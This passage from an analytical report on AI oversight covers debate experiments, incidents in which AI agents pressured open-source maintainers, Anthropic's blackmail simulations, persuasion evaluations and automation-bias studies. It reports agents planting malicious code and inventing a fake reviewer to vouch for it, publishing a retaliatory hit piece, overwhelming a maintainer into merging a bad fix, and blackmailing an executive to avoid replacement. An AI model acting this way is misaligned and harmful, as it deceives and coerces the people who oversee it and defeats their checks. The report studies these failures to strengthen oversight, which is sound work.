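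The judge reaches the right verdict by checking one payment out of 1,024, without trusting either side. This works only if the honest debater knows which subtotal is false, the judge can read the receipt, and the question can be broken into parts. Theorists also worry about "obfuscated arguments", which contain an error that neither debater can find.

#### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

Early results were discouraging, including those in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022). The next experiments allowed longer exchanges and used the same kind of reading questions as the Wen study. The debaters could read the whole passage and quote from it, but the judge saw only the parts they quoted.

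*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) compared debate between people with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for people who had neither a debate nor the passage the questions were about.

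"Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers" (2024) found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. A single adviser's skill, by contrast, makes a wrong answer harder to reject. In a debate, both sides become more skilled, but the one defending the truth seems to benefit more because it can find real support in the passage.

These experiments gave the judges a large advantage, however. Software marked the quotations that appeared in the passage, so judges could tell when a debater had invented one. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested language models as judges on other subjects, namely mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes debate's benefit over consultancy there as smaller.

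#### Later studies

People already have strong opinions about many real questions, unlike questions about a story they have never read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19. Compared with a single adviser, debate moved people's confidence more reliably toward the truth and less often led them to abandon a correct belief. The effect depended on what they already believed and how strongly. Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, and language models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

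*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a gain that chance would rarely produce, though the judges were still wrong more than four times in ten. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value for that increase was 1.0, which is no evidence of a real effect.

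Its findings also differ from those of the COVID-19 study on whether machines could replace the human judge. The two studies used different questions and models, so the difference may be due to how capable the judging model is. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports a result consistent with this explanation. In debates between language models on one set of factual questions, a more capable judge improved the outcome, while more capable debaters made no difference.

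Debate may also help with the original problem of training on approval. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a weaker language model as the judge, in place of human raters, and trained a stronger model to satisfy it. Having an opponent argue against the stronger model's answers kept the judge from becoming less accurate during training. But the task was mathematics, where an opponent can point to a definite mistake.

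#### Skill and truth

The usual objection to debate is that a judge can only reward the side that seems right to her, which may be the side with the better speaker. Matching two equally skilled debaters partly solves this, because their skill should cancel out. It does not cancel out if the judge is biased, because a system arguing for the answer she already favours has an easier task. Training could also teach debaters to exploit her beliefs and intuitions, which some researchers call "judge hacking".

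*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their own stated beliefs. This favours the truth when those beliefs are accurate, but a sincerely mistaken model would have the same advantage.

Debate assumes that the two systems compete, but *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* warns that advanced systems could work together to deceive the judge. Even without cooperating, two copies of one model may make the same error, as Bostrom's several oracles could.

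The evidence for debate is best where the judge can check something at the end, such as a quotation or a step in a calculation. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* acknowledges that debate may work differently for value judgements, because persuasive or sycophantic arguments are harder to tell from sound ones when no answer can be proved right. A reviewer deciding whether a risk is worth taking could hear an excellent debate and still have nothing to check.

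## Pressure on reviewers: red-team tests and incidents

Most people in the experiments described so far had agreed to take part in a study. In 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, put pressure on reviewers who had not consented. These reviewers were maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Anyone can propose a change to such software, but it takes effect only if a maintainer accepts it, so the maintainer is a human in the loop. Much of the discussion happens publicly on sites such as GitHub, so outsiders can read what the agents wrote.

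### The AI Security Institute's runs of July 2026

The most serious case began as a red-team test, in which testers try to bring out a system's harmful behaviour before others encounter it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. To find the limits of their ability, it gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, a setup that ordinary customers do not get.

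AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs. In ten of them, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs were not independent, however, because one agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

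In the worst incident, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the agent seems to have wrongly believed that the project was connected to its task. It hid the code in a proposed change, then emailed the project's two maintainers under invented names.

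Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, had been looking for projects to help with during a job search when he publicly warned that the change contained malware (Reuters, 2026). The agent denied it, then used a second account to pose as a German engineer who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. A summary of the model's reasoning shows that it planned to wait a few minutes before posting the second comment so the two would not look coordinated. The agent then used the first account to thank the second for its independent verification.

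Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He checked with Claude and held firm, and the project's creator eventually rejected the change. AISI's summary says a human maintainer caught the malicious code, but in Reuters' account, an outsider who happened to be reading caught it first, and the maintainer later agreed with him.

Asking somebody else is one of the most common protections against persuasion, and the invented engineer undermines it. A second opinion is useful only if it is independent, and here the agent supplied it. Demir's own check had the same weakness to a lesser degree, because Claude and Mythos 5 come from the same company and could share blind spots. It still worked, probably because he had a concrete question about code that anyone could inspect.

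AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone, but it had not told it not to. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the challenge appear impossible to solve without going beyond the intended task. Those instructions explain only part of the behaviour, since agents acted similarly in some runs where they had everything they needed. Willison was not surprised that agents with open internet access and no hacking filters attacked real targets.

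AISI also cannot say how far the agent understood that the maintainers were real. If it took them for characters in an exercise, the case is weaker evidence that it would knowingly deceive people, though the maintainers would have received the same messages either way.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a small speed improvement proposed by MJ Rathbun, an agent running on OpenClaw, which is software that lets people set up their own autonomous agents. According to Willison, the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

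The post was about 1,100 words long. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says it was meant to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. He had refused the code because the project requires a human in the loop for new contributions, not because of its quality. He had also intended the task as practice for beginners, and writing it up for them took longer than making the change himself would have. The maintainers would have turned the code down anyway, because they later decided that the improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the machine running it to be worth having.

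The post did not change his decision, but it persuaded some of its other readers. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog rather than to his account or the full discussion. Commenters are not a random sample, and some may already have disliked the project's policy. Still, the pattern is consistent with readers treating one side's case as the whole story.

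Shambaugh thinks he was unusually well prepared. He already knew the author was an AI agent, so he did not fear that an obsessive person might come after him. He had removed his personal information from data brokers, and he had time to write a detailed public answer the same day. A maintainer with an embarrassing secret, or no audience of his own, might have found it harder to ignore the post.

#### What the operator did

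It remains unclear what part the person who set up the agent played in the attack. A log of the agent's GitHub activity shows that it worked for 59 hours without a break and that the post appeared eight hours in. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. A person is unlikely to have typed each message, but the log doesn't include the agent's initial instructions, so the operator could have told it in advance to retaliate against anyone who stood in its way.

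The agent also had a "soul" document, a file describing its personality, which both the operator and the agent could edit, so an aggressive line in it could have come from either. The agent's statements do not make clear which. In one comment it said its operator had told it, after the incident, to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers, but it also seemed to say that it had deployed itself.

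The operator later came forward anonymously and, Shambaugh reports, called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. According to a copy of Shambaugh's post on Longterm Wiki, the operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see all of the agent's activity. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. Nobody appears to have verified this account independently.

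Shambaugh puts the chance that a human was pretending to be an AI at 5%, according to the technology site Slashdot. He thinks the agent most likely researched, wrote and published the attack by itself, and that the operator then became too interested in the result to stop it. He also argues that the exact division of responsibility matters little to the people targeted, which is true for a maintainer deciding how to respond. But that division is crucial for judging whether models attack reviewers without being told to, and the case is weak evidence on that question.

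### A maintainer who gave in

The maintainers in these two cases refused, but another maintainer gave in. In May 2026, Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for the Linux-based operating system Fedora, complained publicly about a contributor's account that seemed to be running an AI agent. The account had closed bug reports it had no authority over and posted confident explanations, some of them wrong. It also submitted an incorrect fix to Anaconda, Fedora's installer, and answered objections with machine-written justifications that "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix".

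It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* reports that the Anaconda team reversed the change, but two related changes had already gone out in a release. The account's owner said someone had stolen his credentials and he was not involved. It is unknown who ran the agent or why.

This is the clearest of the three cases in which text got a real reviewer to approve something harmful after he had objected to it. It falls short of the resolve claim, because a reviewer who raises objections has not necessarily decided to refuse regardless of the arguments. Williamson's description is also second-hand, and the maintainer may have been convinced rather than worn down. But if Williamson is right, the agent didn't need a brilliant argument, because it could keep answering for longer than a busy person could keep objecting. The AI in the debating contests similarly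 owed its lead to the amount of text it produced.

The agent may not have been trying to mislead anyone. A model that defends its own wrong fix in good faith can exhaust a reviewer just as much as a dishonest model can.

### Threats in simulation

In *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, Anthropic used simulations to test a harsher kind of pressure. In the best-known one, a model handling email for a fictional company read messages showing that an executive was about to replace it with another system and that he was having an affair. The researchers deliberately left the model few ways to prevent the replacement other than blackmailing him over the affair, then counted how often it did so.

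Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. These high rates show that the behaviour was not specific to one company's training. They are little guide to how often it would occur in an ordinary office, where an agent would seldom have a secret to exploit, a deadline and no alternative all at once.

The models used coercion rather than persuasion. Because no human received the threats, the simulations measured only how often models made them, not how often they work. A real executive might have given in to protect his marriage, or he might have reported the message to his colleagues, who would then have had a strong reason to shut the system down immediately.

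The simulated model could do more than send text to the executive. It could also email other people, which made exposure a credible danger. The matplotlib agent could publish freely, but it attacked Shambaugh in public without first offering him a way to avoid it, so he had little to gain by giving in.

Anthropic later reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onward no longer blackmailed anyone in this test. That is a large improvement on 96%, but part of it may come from models recognising the scenario. In one version of the original experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said that it was being tested. Good results on one scenario also may not carry over to others. Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model, still invented an engineer to deceive a maintainer.

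### How often models agree to try

In August 2025, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, released the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval, which directly measures a model's willingness to persuade. The tested model is given a claim, a user's opening opinion and an instruction to persuade the user, who is played by another model. The score is the share of cases in which the tested model tries to persuade, whether or not its argument is convincing. The topics range from whether cake is better than pie to recruitment for terrorism.

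In the 2025 results, leading models refused almost every direct request for help with a crime, but many readily agreed to persuade someone else to commit one. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models in February 2026. The table gives approximate attempt rates.

| Topic | Leading models, August 2025 | GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
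|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful acts | 25% or more | Near 0% | 90% |
| Conspiracy theories and undermining human control | Nearly 100% | 80% to 85% | Nearly 100% |

The first row shows that developers can train a capable model to refuse almost all requests on clearly harmful topics. It also shows that a newer model can refuse less often than its predecessor, since the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had attempted only 35% of these topics. The second row matters more for oversight, and it shows only a small improvement. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 still agreed to argue for undermining human control at least four times in five.

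A 100% refusal rate on that subject might not be desirable. People disagree in good faith about how closely to supervise AI systems, and a student may reasonably ask a model to argue for less supervision. But someone who wants to talk an actual overseer out of a safeguard can get the same help from the model.

The rates also depend heavily on test conditions. Gemini 3 Pro's attempt rate on clearly harmful topics fell from about 90% to about 25% with a high reasoning setting. It fell to 75% when the researchers removed two sentences from the instruction, one describing the exercise as research and the other urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. Across successive versions of Gemini, the rate rose and fell with no clear trend. An organisation that relies on a published attempt rate would therefore need to confirm that it is running the same version with the same settings.

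FAR.AI's test measures whether a model obeys an instruction to persuade, so even an exact rate would not show whether the model would pressure or mislead people without one. A system that pressured its own reviewer to get a proposal approved would probably do so without being told to, as the agents in AISI's runs did. A model could refuse every request in the test and still mislead a maintainer while working on a programming task.

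### From attempts to approvals

The number of bad approvals that pressure produces depends on how often a system tries and how often it succeeds:

bad approvals = proposals × share with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

In a hypothetical case where a model submits 10,000 proposals, tries to manipulate the reviewer on 2% of them, and succeeds in 5% of those attempts, the reviewer would give 10 bad approvals. Neither the attempt rate nor the success rate alone is a good measure of danger, because a model does no harm of this kind if either rate is zero, however high the other is.

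A model's inclination to manipulate and its skill at manipulating can also change separately. Kowal and colleagues note that Google's safety report found Gemini 3 Pro more inclined to manipulate than earlier models but found no evidence that it was better at it. They point out that the odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled on average, and that the margins of error were so wide that the study was unlikely to detect a real increase. Because the test was so small, its failure to find greater skill offers little reassurance.

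Researchers measured these success rates in people making low-stakes choices, such as quiz answers and small investments. The maintainers were in a stronger position than most of those participants, because the software stayed as it was unless they acted, so they could ignore the agent. An AI-box gatekeeper also keeps things as they are by refusing, but he has to keep listening for two hours, whereas Shambaugh could close the proposal.

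The maintainers could also check the code themselves, and a competent reader can find what malicious code does. In AISI's case, a suspicious member of the public ran the code in an isolated environment. The agent briefly gained access to that environment, but the isolation stopped it from getting further.

Finally, they could speak publicly. Demir's warning reached the project's creator despite the agent's denials, and Shambaugh's reply gave readers his side. But public discussion has its own risks. The agent in AISI's runs used the same open forum to manufacture support, and after the matplotlib attack the news site Ars Technica published an article with Shambaugh quotations that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error.

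The Anaconda maintainer had all three advantages and still accepted the fix. Being able to walk away helps only reviewers who are willing to leave an argument unanswered, and checking takes time that volunteers often lack. AISI says that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not a technical barrier.

We also cannot estimate a success rate from two refusals and one acceptance. All three cases became public because somebody noticed that something was wrong. A maintainer who accepts malicious code on the word of an invented colleague and never finds out would not report it.

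## People who must approve what an AI recommends

The Anaconda maintainer accepted a bad fix after a long argument. Reviewers can also approve bad proposals that nobody has argued for, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Where this bias is strong, a system can get a harmful proposal approved without any skill at persuasion.

### Deferring to a random adviser

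*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested deference to AI advice in two experiments with simulated drone strikes, with 135 and 423 participants. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale images, each shown for about two-thirds of a second and marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, participants could change their answer, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that an error could kill children.

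The robot told participants that it could make mistakes. Its opinions were random, so it disagreed with them half the time, whether they were right or wrong. In the first experiment, participants reversed their answer in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54%. In the second, they reversed their answer in 67.3% of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%.

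In the second experiment, participants reversed their decisions 65.1% of the time when the robot only displayed its verdict in a text box, compared with 67.9% when a humanoid robot spoke and gestured. The low-bandwidth oracle described earlier, which can only choose its answer from a limited list, would therefore offer little protection against this kind of deference.

Changing one's answer could be reasonable. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Suppose someone is right 72% of the time and believes that her adviser is right 80% of the time. When they disagree, the chance that she is right is (0.72 × 0.2) / (0.72 × 0.2 + 0.28 × 0.8), or about 39%, so she should switch. Her mistake is believing that the adviser is 80% accurate, and she had little chance to discover it. Nobody told participants the right answers, and an adviser who was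 80% accurate would have disagreed with her in four or five of the 12 rounds, compared with six for the random robot.

The participants were a university sample and online volunteers, and the task tested visual memory, which has little to do with how armed forces identify targets. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call for studies of soldiers, police and emergency doctors.

### When a human reviewer improves the decision

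*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the systems tested were much older than today's. In more than 95% of the human-AI setups, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. People with AI help did better than people without it by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations overall and 0.27 on tasks that required a decision.

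People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time on their own and 90% with the AI's help. They spotted fake hotel reviews with only 55% accuracy on their own and 69% with help, which was still worse than the AI alone. People who know a subject well are probably also better at knowing when to overrule a machine.

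This is a problem for oversight because, as AI systems improve, reviewers will less often know more than the AI. However, the experiments counted every mistake equally, and an overseer who sometimes overrules good advice may still be worth having if she stops a rare disaster. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a person may have to stay involved for legal or safety reasons, or because the AI's values don't match people's.

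They also found that showing people the AI's explanations made no significant difference on average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and think this average combines two opposite effects. When people saw explanations but never learned the right answers, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people also learned the right answers, the combination did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero. Only 10 of the 74 papers had any condition in which people learned the right answers, and none varied this at random, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. The finding fits the quiz-like experiments of Jones and colleagues, in which people learned to distrust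 a bad assistant only when they saw its mistakes.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Recent medical studies have tested experts using newer systems. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others, after statistical adjustment. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

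Experience only partly protects people from following an AI's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten cases show how a good record can make later errors harder to catch, though a product that was wrong this often would probably lose its users' trust in practice.

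The same deference helps when the advice is right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while wrong support made them less accurate than they were without it. A hospital judging automation bias therefore has to count the patients helped by good advice as well as those harmed by bad advice.

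Not every study finds deference. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a clinical trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' information for specialists. Researchers compared notes by doctors who had received the chatbot's material with notes by doctors who had not, and could tell them apart no better than chance. This suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. But nobody planted errors in the trial, so it doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

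People may also defer less on some subjects than on others. *Robots in the moral loop* reports a field study of military ethical decisions in which participants often doubted that a robot could understand morality, and none described following its advice blindly. Such self-reports are weak evidence, since Holbrook and colleagues' participants might also have denied following a robot blindly. Still, it is plausible that people trust a machine's visual judgments more than its moral ones.

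Deference can also fade. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on Kentucky judges who at first adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool, then drifted back to their old habits. People who review an AI's recommendations could likewise end up ignoring them, which would waste good advice but at least leave the reviewers' judgement independent.

### How often people approve a coding agent's requests

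Coding agents provide the largest record of human approval in everyday work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic made automatic review the default for most paying customers in August 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users had been approving 97% of requests.

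A high approval rate alone doesn't show that reviewers are careless. If 1% of requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99% of all requests. Whether approval works as a check depends on how many of the dangerous requests reviewers stop. The software company Hyrax reports on its blog that in a test by Anthropic, human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did not get worse over time.

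Anthropic sells the product and benefits if it works without interruption. The company reports that business customers who use automatic review complete about 25% more code changes. Outside researchers should repeat the test before anyone relies on its exact numbers. A classifier that does well on a set of test commands may also do worse against an agent that words its commands to get past it. But the human reviewers did so poorly that manual approval would look weak even if the numbers were far off.

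According to Hyrax, users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. People apparently do exercise judgement when the agent presents a single decision that they can understand. However, a plan leaves more room for persuasion and omission than a command does, because it is the agent's own description of what it will do rather than the action itself.

Users seem to check an agent less as they gain experience with it. The Decoder, reporting on an earlier Anthropic study, says that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. They may have learned that the agent is reliable, or they may be tired of approving its actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) supports the second explanation for at least some users. It examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found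 that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had turned approval off, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the user's files.

#### Rules set in advance

One remedy is to let people decide once, before the agent starts, what it may do. Yan (2026) tried this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Their task required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

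| Who decided | Requests per person | Out-of-scope actions blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model, which passed some actions to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The person's own rules, set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

People protected themselves least when they set their own rules. Each person could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 66.8% of the out-of-scope actions, compared with 40.3% among people whom it asked about everything. The model passed all seven out-of-scope actions to the person, but people approved 46% of them.

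Writing the rules may have made people feel safer than they were, but this can't be confirmed from Yan's data. Nothing real was at stake, and an action can go beyond the task without doing harm. For example, more than 80% of participants in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Yan also recruited some participants later and assigned them all to the rules condition, so assignment was not fully random.

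The study is still relevant to the claim about resolve, because a "never" rule is a refusal decided in advance, and the software enforced it without giving the person another chance to give in. The AI-box gatekeepers had also resolved to refuse, but nothing enforced their decision. Yan's participants could have set a "never" rule, but they mostly chose to decide later, and many of them then said yes.

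### One reviewer or two

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them harmful. A reviewer who stops 80% of the harmful ones lets 10 through. If the system's explanations lower her rate to 50%, she lets 25 through. At 13.6%, the rate Anthropic's testers achieved, she would let about 43 through.

Now add a second reviewer, also with an 80% catch rate, who checks whatever the first approves.

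| Arrangement | Harmful recommendations approved |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, unaffected by the text | 10 |
| One reviewer, swayed by the text | 25 |
| Two reviewers with independent errors | 2 |
| Two reviewers whom the same text misleads in the same cases | 10 |

The second reviewer's value depends on what share of the first reviewer's mistakes she catches, which can differ greatly from her overall catch rate. Suppose an AI makes 50 harmful recommendations, and the first reviewer misses 10 because each came with a convincing false explanation. If the second reviewer reads the same explanations, she may approve all 10, even if she rejects nearly all of the other 40.

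Adding a second reviewer takes more time and loses more good recommendations. Suppose each reviewer spends five minutes on a recommendation and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. The first spends 83 hours and rejects about 48 of the 950 good recommendations. The second spends another 76 hours and rejects about 45 more. If the second reviewer's errors are independent of the first's, each extra harm she stops takes nine and a half hours of work and loses between five and six good recommendations. That is worthwhile if the harm is a destroyed database, but not if it is a badly worded email. If the same text misleads both reviewers, the second review uses the same time and loses the same number of good recommendations without stopping any more harm.

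### What the evidence supports

#### Judging before seeing the advice

Having the reviewer decide before she sees the recommendation, as is often suggested, gives weak protection on its own. Holbrook and colleagues' participants had all committed to an answer before the robot gave its opinion, as had the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments before the assistant gave its own. In the first Jones experiment, the last conversation was about a question the participant had felt unsure of, and the assistant always disagreed with the participant's answer. It persuaded the participant in 79% of these conversations. Participants' average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy fell from 51% to 47%.

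People were more likely to keep their first judgement when they were confident in it. Holbrook and colleagues found that participants who resisted the robot had started out about 66% confident, compared with 49% for those who gave in. A quick guess before the advice arrives therefore does little, and a reviewer needs enough time and evidence to form a view she can defend. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that made people think more analytically reduced over-reliance on AI. However, a reviewer who works through every case herself saves little time by using the AI.

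*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes measuring automation bias by how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgement. An organisation can calculate this only if it has recorded what the reviewer thought before seeing the advice. With that record, it could also send every case in which she changed her mind to a colleague, who would then see a small number of cases instead of all of them.

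#### An independent source

Giving reviewers information from outside the system has the best direct evidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained doctors. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with serious errors planted in three. Half of the doctors also saw a figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light and a score that averaged the ratings of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

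The trial tested both additions together, so the traffic light may not account for all of the improvement. The traffic light took almost none of the doctors' time. But three models can share an error even if different companies made them, and doctors might come to trust a green light as uncritically as they trusted ChatGPT. The source must also be one the system can't influence, unlike the invented engineer in AISI's tests.

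Knowing how past decisions turned out is also independent information, and the work of Berger and Jones and their colleagues suggests it matters a great deal. Real outcomes can take years, but an organisation can create test cases whose correct answers it already knows. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends occasionally planting a proposal that is harmless but materially wrong, blocking it before it takes effect, and recording whether the reviewer notices. It also recommends tracking how quickly reviewers approve proposals and how often they edit or reject them. If reviewers approve everything in a few seconds, the agent is effectively acting alone, regardless of the official policy. Planted proposals take up some reviewer time, but they let the organisation measure the catch rate, which was only assumed in the example above.

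#### Delay

None of these experiments tested a compulsory wait before an approval takes effect. The argument for it rests mainly on anecdotes such as SoundLogic's change of mind after his AI-box game. Persuasion seems to take weeks to fade, so a short wait would probably have to work by giving the reviewer time to check facts or ask somebody.

Relieving time pressure might also reduce automation bias directly, but *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the research on time pressure as inconclusive. Delay also holds up good proposals, which can be dangerous when the proposal is a security fix. Delay doesn't protect anyone if the agent can keep acting in the meantime, so *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* includes "actions taken during the delay" among the things to measure when an agent hands control to a person.

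#### Several reviewers

The main argument for adding a second reviewer is that the chance of both people missing a bad proposal is the product of their individual miss rates, but this holds only if their errors are independent. The obvious way to protect that independence is to show the second reviewer the underlying evidence and hide both the system's explanation and the first reviewer's verdict. She may then take longer, because the explanation would also have helped her understand good proposals. The reviewers may also become less careful because they rely on each other, which would lower both catch rates. The organisation could test for this by planting bad proposals and counting how many get past both people.

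#### Refusing without giving reasons

The right to refuse without giving a reason is not enough on its own. Several AI-box gatekeepers had that right and still gave in. Yan's participants had it too, and could refuse an action with one click, but those asked to approve every action still approved two in five of the out-of-scope ones. The right does protect against exhaustion, because a maintainer can refuse without having to keep answering the agent's arguments.

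People seem less likely to reject an AI's recommendation when doing so takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. Many workplaces make refusal harder by asking for a written justification only when someone says no. Asking for one only when someone says yes would shift the extra effort to approval, where a mistake is more dangerous.

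If reviewers don't have to explain their refusals, a prejudiced or lazy reviewer could block good proposals without anyone knowing why. An organisation can limit this by having reviewers explain refusals to a colleague afterwards. The explanation need not go to the AI system, which could use it to write a more persuasive second request.

### European rules on oversight and manipulation

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Under Article 14, a provider must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

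Awareness alone offers limited protection. The doctors in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI, and planted errors still lowered their scores by 14 points. Warnings have also had mixed results elsewhere. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that oversight depends first on how an organisation works and only then on what appears on a screen. That view better fits the evidence for outside information and feedback.

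Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Requiring separate checks comes close to requiring the independence that makes a second reviewer useful. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control where two checks would be disproportionate.

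Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards for companies were late. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amending law took effect on 27 July. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The delay gives companies workable standards before they must comply, but until then the people affected by these systems have to rely on other laws.

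Article 5 of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025. It prohibits AI systems that distort someone's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only where the practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It can cover distortion that nobody intended, which avoids having to prove what a language model meant to do.

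The requirement of significant harm keeps the law from banning ordinary advertising, but it also makes violations hard to test for in advance. Akbulut and colleagues had to measure small losses instead and treat them as a warning sign. They also argue that developers should test for manipulative behaviour as well as harmful outcomes, because behaviour is what they can reliably observe before release.

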